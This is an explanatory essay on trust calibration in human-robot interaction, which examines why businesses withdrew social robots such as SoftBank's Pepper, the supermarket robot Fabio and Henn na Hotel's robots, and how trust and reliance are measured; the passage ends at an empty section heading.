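# Why customer-facing social robots were withdrawn, and what this shows about trust calibration

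## What trust calibration means and how it is measured

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. Researchers developed the idea for autopilots and factory controls, and now apply it to robots and to conversational assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT that answer and act through text or speech. Between 2014 and 2021, shops, banks, hotels and care homes introduced humanoid social robots, which are built to deal with people through speech, gesture and gaze. SoftBank's Pepper is the best known. Many of these businesses later returned the robots or switched them off. Customers may have expected more than the robots could do, and may also have given up on them for tasks the robots did well, both of which would be failures of calibration.

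For a BBC television series, researchers at Heriot-Watt University programmed a humanoid robot called Fabio with directions to hundreds of items. It worked in an Edinburgh branch of Margiotta, a family-owned supermarket chain. The NZ Herald reported that when asked for beer, Fabio answered that it was "in the alcohol section". This was true but of little use to a shopper who did not know where that section was, and the robot could not lead the way. Luisa Margiotta, the firm's marketing manager, told The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that it could only name a general location.

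Trust is the shopper's expectation that a system will do what they need when they cannot be sure of it. Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right or does its task, and it depends on how we define the task. Fabio's answer is a success if the task is to say something true, but probably a failure if the task is to help the shopper find the beer. Reliance is what the shopper then does, such as looking for the alcohol section or turning to the nearest member of staff. Even here, trust does not fully determine reliance. A shopper who trusts the robot may still skip it because there is a queue, and one who doubts it may ask anyway because nobody else is around.

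The press accounts of Fabio contain some evidence about reliance and almost none about trust. After a few days, the shop moved the robot to an aisle to offer samples of pulled pork, where it attracted two customers every 15 minutes, compared with 12 for human staff. But customers who declined the pork may still have trusted the robot's directions. Luisa Margiotta said that people seemed to avoid the robot, but also that they seemed to enjoy engaging with it. The end of the trial doesn't show whether customers trusted the robot either. Newspapers wrote that the shop had sacked Fabio, but the robot had been due to stay for only one week, and in Axios' *What really happened to Fabio the robot* (2018), Oliver Lemon, the professor behind the project, objected that "fired" was not what had happened.

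### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. Misuse shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse commonly follows false alarms. When a danger is rare, most of the warnings from even a sensitive alarm can be false, and people learn to ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without properly considering how this affects human performance. This category is relevant to customer-facing robots because it places the mistake with the business. A shop that uses a robot to give directions when it cannot walk to the shelves has arguably made an error before any customer decides whether to trust the robot.

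In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See set out to explain how trust leads people to misuse and disuse automation. They begin with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

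Lee and See's definition of trust is still the dominant one. They define it as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A supermarket shopper who trusts a robot risks only a wasted walk, so findings about pilots should be applied to shoppers with caution. Lee and See place the attitude in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator who trusts the automation and means to use it can run out of time to switch it on, or can decide that switching it on is more trouble than it is worth.

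Appropriate reliance depends in part on how well trust matches capability. Overtrust is trust above what the system's reliability warrants, and it can lead to misuse. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below that level, and it can lead to disuse. The corresponding behaviors are overreliance, which is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See also want trust to have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust. A customer who gives every machine a trust rating of six out of ten may be about right on average, but that trust has poor resolution because it doesn't vary with capability.

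### Why calibration is judged task by task

A system can be good at one thing and bad at another, and Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that reflects such differences. Fabio's "hello gorgeous", high fives and jokes charmed customers at first, but its directions didn't help them find what they wanted. A shopper who expected a cheerful greeting and no useful directions would have been well calibrated, but a single trust score could not represent both expectations.

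Averaging across tasks can hide miscalibration. Suppose a robot handles all 50 greetings correctly but gives useful directions in only 20 of 50 cases, so its overall reliability is 70%. A customer who trusts it at 70% for both tasks appears perfectly calibrated, but undertrusts the greetings by 30 percentage points and overtrusts the directions by 30. Capability also varies with conditions. Fabio struggled with background noise, so its answer to the same question deserved more trust in a quiet shop than in a busy one.

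People report different levels of trust in the language models behind conversational assistants depending on the topic. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents reported at least some trust in these models for information on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, compared with 38% for personal relationships. We cannot tell whether this trust is calibrated without knowing how accurate the models are on each topic.

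### One customer and 100 answers

Suppose a customer asks a shop robot for directions 100 times, and the robot is right 70 times. The customer follows 65 of the right answers and 24 of the 30 wrong ones.

| | Robot right | Robot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer follows | 65 | 24 | 89 |
| Customer does not follow | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Overreliance is only possible when the robot is wrong, and this customer accepted 24 of its 30 wrong answers, a rate of 80%. Underreliance is only possible when the robot is right, and the customer rejected 5 of its 70 right answers, a rate of 7%. The customer's main problem is therefore accepting wrong answers.

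The customer followed the robot's answers 89% of the time, but that figure alone is not enough to calculate overreliance or underreliance. It would be the same for a customer who followed all 70 right answers and 19 of the 30 wrong ones, with overreliance of 63% and no underreliance. It would also be the same for one who followed all 30 wrong answers and 59 of the right ones, with overreliance of 100% and underreliance of 16%. If the robot were right 89 times out of 100, a customer could even reach 89% without making any mistakes, by following exactly the right answers. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that eight used this overall rate of agreement. They point out that it does not show whether people were right to agree.

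Following 80% of the robot's wrong answers does not necessarily show overtrust. Suppose the customer, when asked, correctly says that the robot is right about 70% of the time. If wrong answers look just like right ones, following the robot every time may well be sensible in an unfamiliar shop, and it produces overreliance of 100% from perfectly calibrated trust. This customer cannot tell the good answers from the bad. The definition of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis adopt includes that ability, along with acting on it. The customer in the table has a little of it, following 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

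Whether that little is worth having depends on whether the customer can ask someone else. Blind compliance would take the customer to the right shelf 70 times. Selective compliance does so 65 times, or 76 if a well-informed member of staff answers the 11 times the customer rejects the robot's answer. With nobody to ask, selective compliance may leave the customer worse off than blind compliance.

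The 24 may also overstate the robot's influence. If the customer already had the same wrong shelf in mind on ten of those occasions, the robot changed nothing on those ten. Experimenters deal with this by having people answer first, then see the advice, then revise if they wish; 20 of the 22 studies in the review worked this way. Researchers can then look only at disagreements, and count how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who start out right resist bad advice. Shoppers don't state a guess before they ask, so researchers can't make the same counts from ordinary use in a shop.

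### Questionnaires and behaviour

Because trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, list 16 kinds of self-report measure and nine kinds of behavioural measure. The most common measure was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question about how much the participant trusted the system. Robot researchers also often write their own questions. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot studies, 26.5% of papers used custom questions and 20.6% used validated instruments.

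A questionnaire item bears directly on trust calibration only if the answer can be compared with how the robot actually performed. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires side by side. In one, participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and a researcher can compare that estimate with the true figure. In the other, they rate statements such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy", for which there is no true figure.

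Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they follow a recommendation, hand over a task, take back control, or check an answer before acting on it. These measures are rarer than self-report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of trust in artificial agents, counted 46 studies that used self-report alone and seven that observed decisions or actions. In five of those seven, participants never interacted with a real agent.

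Questionnaires and behaviour are both imperfect measures of trust. Questionnaires either interrupt the task or depend on memory afterwards, and Kohn and colleagues report that the most popular one is biased towards positive answers. Behaviour has causes other than trust. Busy people go along with a machine because they have no attention left to check it, people facing high risks rely on themselves, and people who are confident in their own ability may ignore a system they think well of. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that one person may follow a system because they think highly of it and another even though they don't, and their behaviour will look the same.

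Unsurprisingly, some studies find a close relationship between the two kinds of measure and others find a wide gap. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) gives a clear example of a gap. The study analysed data from 80 online participants who judged whether images held more blue or orange squares, at a ratio of 51 to 49. After each first answer, an automated aid gave its recommendation, and participants could switch. For half of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials; for the rest, it fell from 100% to 50%. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate whether they could trust the aid.

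Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups, but behaviour changed. When people disagreed with the aid, they became more inclined to switch to its answer as it improved and less inclined as it got worse. The effect was modest, and neither trend was statistically significant on its own, though the difference between them was. People may have changed their behaviour without noticing that the aid had changed. When an aid is always right, everyone who disagrees with it is wrong and probably unsure, so they switch easily. When it is right half the time, many of those who disagree are right and have better reason to keep their answer. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, people's reliance on an aid can track its reliability even when their trust in it does not change.

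People may also use a system they don't trust because it is convenient. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI systems invent facts and are bad at mathematics, but still used them because nothing else was available at two in the morning. A shopper who can't see any staff may use a robot for much the same reason.

Trust is also hard to measure outside the laboratory because participants may drop out. Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, ran a robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 supplied usable questionnaires at both the start and the end. Their trust at the end averaged 4.9 on a seven-point scale, but the other 32 could easily include people who had lost patience with the robot. The team also logged 186 interactions. Because the drinks were free, return visits are evidence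 of a liking for coffee at least as much as of trust in the robot.

Following advice is harder to define for conversational assistants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that a user may accept the outline of an answer but reject a fact in it, that influence builds up over many turns, and that relationship advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. They suggest looking at how much of the output people keep, whether they check it, and whether they achieve what they wanted. Conversation logs cover only part of this. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that logs show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

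Anthropomorphism means attributing human abilities, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It can change how much people trust a robot even when the robot's reliability stays the same. A customer who gets a fluent greeting from a robot with a face may assume that it also understands questions asked in a strong accent, and so trust it with a task it does badly.

The novelty effect is a rise in interest or approval that comes from a thing being new and fades with exposure. It can inflate both kinds of measurement, since people may try a robot out of curiosity and then rate it generously. A one-week trial, like Fabio's, is too short to distinguish curiosity from lasting trust.

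## Which robots were withdrawn, and the reasons given

Fabio spent only a week in its shop, but some businesses kept Pepper for years, so Pepper is the more useful case for understanding why businesses gave up such robots. Most of the evidence comes from journalists' interviews with managers and company insiders and from SoftBank's own sales presentations, and hardly any comes from the people who talked to the robots.

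### Pepper from launch to the end of production

SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, bought the French robotics firm Aldebaran in 2012, and Aldebaran designed Pepper for it. In June 2014, SoftBank announced Pepper as the first personal robot to read emotions, at a base price of 198,000 yen, or about $1,800 at the 2021 exchange rate (SoftBank, 2014). Visitors to two SoftBank phone shops could talk to it from the next day. Public sales began on 20 June 2015, according to Guinness World Records' *First mass-produced humanoid service robot*. The Wall Street Journal's *Humanoid Robot Keeps Getting Fired From His Jobs* (2021) reports that the first 1,000 units sold out in a minute.

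The price, plus a monthly fee of 14,800 yen, put Pepper beyond most households. Reuters reporter Sam Nussey explains in *SoftBank's robotics ambitions short circuit as Pepper loses power* that SoftBank quickly had to concentrate on businesses. Robohub's *Softbank will take pre-orders for enterprise version of Pepper starting Oct 1* (2015) gives the rental terms as 55,000 yen a month for three years, or 1.98 million yen in all, after which SoftBank would take the robot back. So every rented Pepper would leave its workplace unless the business signed a new contract. A shop that "sent Pepper back" after three years may simply have let its contract expire.

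In January 2016 Ken Miyauchi, president of SoftBank's telecoms company, said that more than 500 companies had taken Pepper. In *スマートロボットがつくる未来の世界* ("The future world that smart robots create"), Miyauchi (2016) presented the robot as a remedy for Japan's labour shortage, at a "monthly salary" of 55,000 yen. The numbers Miyauchi gave for seven outside customers, including 70 Nissan dealerships and 150 shops where Pepper sold Nestlé coffee machines, add up to about 260 shops or robots. SoftBank planned to have Pepper in 2,000 of its own phone shops by the end of February. Two of Nussey's sources later said that SoftBank had propped up Pepper's early sales by putting the robots in its own shops, and Miyauchi's figures fit that account.

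SoftBank also tried giving Pepper harder work than greeting people. SoftBank Robotics' *ソフトバンクロボティクスの新たな取り組みに関する記者発表会* (2017), a press presentation, describes a Pepper at an Aeon shopping mall that used a chatbot to answer visitors' questions. By the company's own count, the share of correct answers rose from 37% on 4 August to 73% on 28 September. A visitor who got a useless answer in early August could reasonably have stopped asking, but still avoiding the robot in late September, when most of its answers were correct, would have been undertrust.

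In a home-improvement store, Pepper looked up products in the shop's database and told customers which aisle to go to, which was more than Fabio did. It guided an average of 30 people a day. At the 2015 rental price, that is about 60 yen a person, excluding software and set-up. SoftBank didn't say how many people came into the store, so it is unclear whether 30 is a lot.

The end of Pepper's production became public in June 2021, when Nussey reported in *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production* that SoftBank had stopped making the robot the year before, after producing only 27,000. A month later, Nussey added that sales had fallen below 100 units in some months, according to internal documents. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021) reported in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions* that a SoftBank spokeswoman had confirmed the halt to Bloomberg.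 She said that production stopped in August 2020 and that unsold stock had piled up, but she left open the possibility of a restart.

SoftBank denied that this meant the end of Pepper. The Star's *Japan's SoftBank says Pepper robot remains 'alive' and well* quotes its spokesperson Ai Kitamura as saying there was "absolutely no change to our Pepper business". The denial is compatible with the halt in production, since a company can keep renting out robots it no longer makes. According to minutes of a meeting in Paris, which Nussey saw and SoftBank disputed, sales of new units would end by 2023 at the latest because parts were becoming obsolete. Kazutaka Hasumi, the robotics unit's marketing chief, predicted that SoftBank would still be selling Pepper in five years.

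Insiders told Nussey that Pepper sold poorly because it broke down often, it could do little, and poor relations between managers in Tokyo and engineers in Paris held back its development. Hyuga and Alpeyev report that the French engineers complained about unwieldy software, and that the robot's "emotion engine", its main selling point, switched between moods too quickly to seem natural. Morten Paulsen, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told Nussey that an iPad could do nearly everything Pepper did. Industry watchers told The Wall Street Journal much the same about smart speakers and phone assistants, which were cheaper and more reliable.

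### Three counts of Pepper, and the sale of Aldebaran

The figure of 27,000 comes from one unnamed source and refers to robots made. SoftBank Robotics' *新プロダクト・戦略発表会* (2022), a strategy presentation, gives worldwide sales as more than 20,000. Aldebaran counted 17,000 sold, according to Demaitre's *Aldebaran, maker of Pepper and Nao robots, put in receivership* (2025). Unsold stock explains part of the gap between robots made and robots sold, but not why Aldebaran, the designer, counted at least 3,000 fewer sales than SoftBank Robotics, the seller. None of these figures shows how many robots were in service or how many were withdrawn.

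Demaitre's one figure on renewals is that only 15% of companies in 2015 planned to renew their three-year contracts. This is hard to use because SoftBank didn't start taking orders for the business version until October 2015, so no customer was near a renewal that year. If the figure is really from around 2018, it would mean that most early customers intended to leave when their contracts ended.

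From February 2022, SoftBank offered businesses a one-year contract instead of a three-year one, as well as a one-month plan, the Japanese trade site drone.jp reported. On the standard plan, at 69,800 yen a month, SoftBank also wrote and updated what the robot said, which businesses had probably found a chore.

That same year, SoftBank sold its European robotics business to United Robotics Group, a German company, which restored the name Aldebaran. The new owner stopped funding Aldebaran in 2024, after a year in which the business lost about $29 million on its operations. A French judicial panel put the firm into receivership on 2 June 2025. In July, Maxvision, a Shenzhen company that makes biometric and video identification systems, bought its core assets, including the rights to Pepper. The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025) lists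 border security, education and eldercare among the buyer's intended markets. SoftBank introduced Pepper+ in February 2026, so at least the name is still in use.

### What the customers reported

Nissei Eco, a plastics manufacturer that also ran a funeral business, rented a Pepper, dressed it as a Buddhist priest and programmed it to chant sutras. The robot kept breaking down in practice runs, and the company ended the lease. "What if it refused to operate in the middle of a ceremony?" the manager, Osamu Funaki, asked The Wall Street Journal. His low trust in the robot was well calibrated after repeated breakdowns, but the case is evidence only about his trust, since the article mentions no mourners who saw the robot perform.

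Ittokai, which runs nursing homes near Tokyo, used three Peppers to lead singing and exercises. In January 2016 Miyauchi presented it as a success story about bringing smiles to the elderly. Masataka Iida, an Ittokai executive, told the Journal that residents were excited at first because the robots were new, but "lost interest sooner than expected". Pepper knew only a few exercises, and mechanical faults sometimes stopped it mid-session. Ittokai gave up the robots after three years, at a total cost of roughly $97,000, or about $900 a month each. SoftBank's standard contract also lasted three years, so we can probably infer little from the withdrawal date about when residents lost interest.

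Mizuho, one of Japan's largest banks, also stopped using Pepper. It introduced the robot at a press ceremony in 2015 and had it in ten branches by January 2016. Miyauchi said that more than a tenth of the customers Pepper dealt with there went on to the counter. In 2021 a spokeswoman told the Journal that the robot was no longer with the bank, but declined to say more. It is therefore not publicly known whether customers stopped listening to Pepper's suggestions or the bank found a better use for the floor space.

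The only user quoted at any length in the Journal's article had Pepper at home. Tsutsumu Ishikawa, a technology journalist, bought one after watching SoftBank's chief executive describe life with a chatty robot. It couldn't recognise the family's faces or hold a proper conversation. When it came back from a repair, it greeted Ishikawa with "Nice to meet you!" Ishikawa returned it in 2018, having spent at least $9,000. Ishikawa clearly expected the robot to do things it couldn't, and was disappointed. This is only one person's experience, though, and a robot at home has to do things that a robot in a bank lobby doesn't.

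Henn na Hotel, which opened in 2015 at a theme park in Nagasaki prefecture, made the largest single withdrawal. Hideo Sawada, the founder of the travel agency behind it, said he wanted it to be the most efficient hotel in the world and planned up to 100 such hotels within five years, according to The Independent's *Japan robot hotel fires most of its 'annoying' robotic staff*. In 2019 the hotel decided to remove more than half of its 243 robots. Many of the 243, including luggage carriers and an automated gardener, were not social robots.

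The robots had not reduced costs or work. Hotel Management's *Japan's Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019) reported that staff worked overtime to repair them, and that the front-desk robot couldn't answer basic questions. Churi, the talking assistant in each bedroom, mistook snoring for voice commands and repeatedly woke guests. According to Engadget's *Japan's robot hotel 'fires' over half its robotic workers*, Sawada and the hotel's manager, Takeyoshi Oe, also said that the technology dated quickly and was expensive to replace, and Sawada said that robots sometimes just "annoy people". The hotel kept some robots that did their job well, and Engadget counts the mechanical arm that stores luggage among the successes.

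The snoring complaints show very little about calibration, because being woken by a machine at night is annoying whether or not you trust it. The calls to staff are better evidence. One employee said that work had become easier because guests no longer rang so often for help with the robots. Guests had tried the machines, failed to get what they needed and turned to a person. That was the right thing to do given how badly the robots answered, and if anything the guests calibrated their reliance faster than the hotel did.

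Fabio left because its week was up, so it doesn't belong among the withdrawals. The story that it was sacked began with the BBC programme itself, and Oliver Lemon told Axios that somebody had thought this a "humorous angle". The owners did have doubts about robots in their shops, mainly because of the kind of shop they ran. Elena Margiotta said that customers loved talking to staff who knew them, and doubted that a robot could replace this. Shoppers might miss those conversations even if they completely trusted a robot's directions.

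### The causes, case by case

| Case | Causes reported | Who gave them | Evidence about users' trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, end of production | Unsold stock, breakdowns, narrow function, cheaper tablets and smart speakers, conflict between Tokyo and Paris | SoftBank (stock only), unnamed insiders, outside observers | No |
| Nissei Eco (funerals) | Breakdowns in practice runs | Manager | No, only about the manager's trust |
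| Ittokai (nursing homes) | Loss of interest, few exercises, breakdowns | Executive | Weak: interest is not trust |
| Mizuho (bank) | None | Spokeswoman, who declined to explain | No |
| Ishikawa (home) | Unrecognised faces, poor conversation, cost | The owner | Yes, for one user |
| Henn na Hotel | Extra work for staff, no savings, breakdowns, unanswered questions, ageing technology, annoyance | Manager, president, staff, guests | Some: guests turned to staff for help |
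| Fabio (supermarket) | End of a planned one-week trial | Researcher | No |

Most of these causes concern the machine or the business rather than users' trust. A breakdown makes a robot less reliable, but repair logs don't measure how much trust users lose as a result. The quarrel between Tokyo and Paris affected customers only by making the product worse. Cost has even less to do with trust, since a bank may be certain that Pepper will greet everyone who walks in and still prefer a cheaper tablet.

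Loss of interest is closer to a loss of trust than the other reasons are, but interest can fall while trust rises. Ittokai's residents may have been bored because they knew what Pepper would do next. Takayuki Furuta, a roboticist at Chiba Institute of Technology, instead told the Journal that a human shape leads people to expect human intelligence. His explanation concerns calibration, but it comes from an outside expert, not from the customers.

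Breakdowns can't be the whole explanation either, because customers ordered another SoftBank robot that also broke down. Two of Nussey's sources said that Whiz, an automated vacuum cleaner for businesses, could clean only open spaces and was prone to faults. Sales staff struggled to persuade customers to pay $500 a month for it. Yet SoftBank Robotics said it received orders for 8,000 in one quarter of 2021, when the pandemic had raised demand for cleaning. Businesses seem to have put up with an unreliable machine when it did a job they needed done. SoftBank executives recalled that when Pepper first appeared, people often asked whether it could vacuum.

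### The staff's side

Staff decide much of what happens between a robot and a customer. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-day experiment at a bedding shop in Japan with Sota, a childlike robot 28 centimetres tall. Sota conversed using OpenAI's GPT-4 models, so its command of language was far better than Pepper's in 2016. The shop ran as usual for four days, had Sota at the entrance for four days, and had it there on a specially made display unit for another four. Clerks chose whether to approach customers. Song and colleagues then interviewed the manager and five clerks.

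They report most results as percentages of the people who stopped. Converted back into numbers, they look like this:

| | No robot | Robot | Robot on display unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by | 20,180 | 21,938 | 20,035 |
| Stopped | 147 | 328 | 497 |
| Stopped, adults only | 112 | 81 | 89 |
| Clerk approached | 29 | 44 | 24 |
| Went in with a clerk | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Bought something | 17 | 18 | 13 |

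With the display unit, the robot more than tripled the number of people who stopped, but purchases didn't rise. Many of the extra people were children, who don't buy mattresses. "We don't actually want child traffic," the manager said. Because of the children, the percentages understate how active the clerks were. When the robot arrived without the unit, the number of people clerks approached rose from 29 to 44, but this was a smaller share of those who stopped, down from 20% to 13%.

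But the increase in children doesn't explain why so few customers went into the shop with a clerk, since the number who did also fell. The clerks said this was because they didn't like to interrupt. Sota paused before replying and sometimes misheard, so the clerks couldn't tell when a conversation was over, and by the time it was, curious families had often seen enough and left. The numbers are small and come from one shop, but the case suggests that a robot can hinder sales even when no one trusts it too much or too little.

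SoftBank had reported a much better result from Yamada Denki, an electronics chain that tried Pepper in four branches in October 2016. On one weekend day, about 370 people stopped in front of the Peppers selling hair dryers at two branches, and about 80 used the app. In a survey of those who stopped, 91% had not planned to buy a dryer, but 56% said talking to Pepper had made them keener to buy. SoftBank's *Pepper が家電売場でクーポンを配布して商品説明。接客した半数以上が購入を前向きに検討* treats this as proof that the promotion worked, and mentions that some people bought, but not how many. The survey measured shoppers' stated interest in buying, whereas Song and colleagues counted what shoppers did.

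Staff and managers can also stop a robot before any customer meets it. A team from Glasgow and Stockholm spent months trying to place a multilingual robot, Furhat, in a university's student services centre. They sat beside the support officers to learn what students ask, and agreed a start date in January 2024. Then the management changed for a second time, and the new managers cancelled by email. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team regained the centre's agreement by showing videos of the robot and every dialogue it might produce, and by asking only for a table. The study went ahead just before the 2024/25 academic year.

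Staff at a Scottish charity for refugees and asylum seekers at first refused the robot. They had never seen it work and couldn't picture it in the room where volunteers met visitors. After a live demonstration they agreed, but put it in the lounge, where people could choose whether to talk to it. They also changed its job. A manager suggested using it to enrol visitors in English courses, but the charity didn't want to open its database and the colleges didn't cooperate. The robot now explains how to use a bicycle rental app instead. At both sites a demonstration changed people's minds, so part of the resistance was probably undertrust, or at least a lack of anything to base trust on. Undertrust doesn't explain the separate problem of a manager inheriting somebody else's project.

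Fabio's team had expected shop workers to be hostile, but Lemon told The Herald that staff liked having a robot to deal with the constant questions about where things were, and that one of them cried when the researchers packed it away. This is surprising, given Luisa Margiotta's complaint that its directions weren't very helpful. The staff may have been glad of any help, or of the company, but Lemon's is the only account of what they thought.

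Robots that create extra work for staff aren't always withdrawn. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in transit spaces such as airports, found that the robots depended on a lot of unnoticed work by cleaners, who still thought the robots saved them time. At Henn na Hotel, the robots took up more staff time than they saved, and staff also had to handle phone calls from guests.

Contractors can have commercial reasons to refuse robots. SoftBank Robotics found that cleaning companies were reluctant to adopt its floor-cleaning robots because they make their money by supplying workers. In May 2022 it set up its own cleaning company to bypass them.

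### Which robots reach the news

A robot priest that breaks down makes a better news story than a robot that takes temperatures in a hospital for three years. The Wall Street Journal gave far more space to failures than to the Peppers that were still teaching children, entertaining diners at a Tokyo café and receiving Covid-19 patients at quarantine hotels. SoftBank Robotics claimed that Pepper was serving customers in Japan more than five million times a year, based on data from March 2020 to April 2021, a period that includes the month when production stopped. This is the company's own figure and doesn't measure how many customers got what they wanted, but it suggests that many businesses were still using their robots.

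The number of articles about a case is a poor guide to the amount of evidence. Hotel Management took much of its account of Henn na Hotel from Business Insider and the Mirror, and The Independent took the detail about snoring from The Wall Street Journal. The AI Incident Database includes the Journal's article on Pepper and Hotel Management's on the hotel, but because it is a public catalogue of AI failures, it has no entries for robots that gave no trouble. SoftBank's case studies have the opposite bias, and two of the customers that Miyauchi praised in 2016 had dropped Pepper by 2021. Without a list of all the businesses that rented Pepper and when each gave it up, nobody can say what share withdrew it early.

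Deployments that managers or staff refused are even harder to count. The two in Glasgow are on record because the researchers chose to write a failure report.

### Service humanoids in 2026

At a retail industry event in Tokyo in October 2026, exhibitors showed humanoid robots that stock shelves, pack products and serve customers in more than 20 languages, according to News On Japan's *Humanoid Robots Set to Enter Japanese Convenience Stores*. Pepper also did well in demonstrations, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of how the new robots will perform in shops.

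The service robots that businesses already use in large numbers mostly carry things and clean. Bear Robotics' *ベア・ロボティクス、キニシ・ロボティクスを買収し、エンドツーエンドの物理AIロボティクスプラットフォームを完成させる* (2026), a press release, says the company has more than 16,000 robots in commercial service and announces its purchase of Kinisi Robotics, whose KR1 is a wheeled humanoid that grips, sorts and moves goods in warehouses, factories and hotels. SoftBank has also moved towards this kind of robot, and in September 2026 it began selling Servi Q, a restaurant robot for carrying food that it developed with Bear. SoftBank Robotics' *狭い店舗でも安定、止まらない。次世代配膳ロボット「Servi Q」販売開始* (2026) advertises that it can pass through a 45-centimetre gap and drive backwards, abilities that a customer can check at a glance.

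Humanoid robots still need repairs, and a Japanese company now has a vehicle for repairing them on site, as Euronews reports in *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs* (2026). At Henn na Hotel, staff worked overtime to repair the robots.

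## How a human shape raises expectations at first meeting

First-time visitors can't tell by looking at a robot like Pepper whether it understands questions, has information about the shop's stock or will recognise a returning customer. They see a head with two eyes, and arms that move when it talks. Businesses often add other human features. When Mizuho put Pepper in a bank lobby, it hung an employee card around the robot's neck, The Wall Street Journal reports. Visitors know what a face, a voice, a name and a staff card mean in a person, and they use that knowledge to guess what the robot can do. Someone who greets customers in a bank can usually say when it closes or find a colleague who knows, so visitors may expect the same of Pepper.

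The guess often goes wrong because a robot can show the outward signs of an ability without having it. A person who turns towards you and nods is probably listening, but a robot can do the same with a microphone, a motor and some simple code. This creates an expectation gap, the difference between what a robot's appearance or presentation leads people to expect and what it can do. The gap exists before the robot makes any mistake, and the first real request exposes it. Shoppers could enjoy Fabio calling them gorgeous, but they learned that its directions were of little use only when they asked where to find beer.

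A smooth greeting can hide a robot's limits for a while. *That Robot Stared Back at Me!*, a study of Pepper as a salesperson, describes two customers who returned the robot's hello and said it was nice to meet Pepper too. One of them also greeted it by name. Greetings are so predictable that a robot can handle them with fixed lines. The study found that customers' first impressions strongly influenced how they then talked with the robot.

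In *Human Expectations of Social Robots* (2016), Kwon, Jung and Knepper argue that making robots more sociable can widen the gap between what people expect of them and what they can do. People generalise from what they know about other people, so sociable behaviour leads them to expect other abilities that the robot may not have. For example, a person who can chat about the weather can normally also pick up a cup, so people may assume that a talking robot can too.

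### Why people see a person in a machine

In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo propose that three factors affect whether people anthropomorphise: available knowledge about humans, the wish to understand and predict, and the wish for company.

People know far more about themselves and each other than about any machine, so they use this knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) adds that they do so more readily when the thing looks or moves like a person. Young children do it most, because they know a lot about themselves before they know much about anything else. This may partly explain why Sota, the childlike robot at the Japanese bedding shop, attracted so many children.

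The wish to predict a thing's behaviour, which psychologists call effectance motivation, can lead people to anthropomorphise it, because treating it as if it had intentions makes its behaviour easier to explain. In an early test, people saw more human traits in a dog that others had judged unpredictable than in one judged predictable. But the dogs may have differed in other ways, such as how attractive they were. Waytz and colleagues therefore varied unpredictability directly, and in a separate experiment gave people an incentive to predict accurately. Greater unpredictability and the incentive each increased anthropomorphism. In a final experiment, anthropomorphising a thing made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

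Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a study in which lonelier participants were more likely to give human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. This is evidence that the wish for company leads people to see human traits in machines.

The first two factors are strong when customers meet an unfamiliar robot in a public place. Most have never met one, so they have little to go on except their knowledge of people. They also have to work out quickly what to say and what the robot will do next, possibly with a queue of strangers watching. The wish for company probably varies more from place to place. It may matter far more to a nursing-home resident than to a parent shopping with two children.

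Under this theory, unpredictability makes people anthropomorphise, so a robot that pauses and jerks for no clear reason could seem more like a person, at least at first. But seeing a mind in a machine is different from expecting it to be competent. In Epley's example, a driver gets angry with a car that won't start, and so treats it as having a mind, while expecting very little of it.

In a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, some participants drove themselves, some rode in a self-driving car that didn't speak, and others rode in a self-driving car called Iris that spoke in a soothing female voice. According to Chicago Booth, riders rated Iris as more intelligent and more trustworthy than the other groups rated their cars. Iris had no face or body, so a name and a voice may be enough to raise people's opinion of a machine's abilities. However, Iris also explained what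 it was doing, which the silent car did not. For example, it told riders that it would slow down because another car had turned into its lane. Some of the extra trust may have come from these explanations.

### The adaptation gap and the habitability gap

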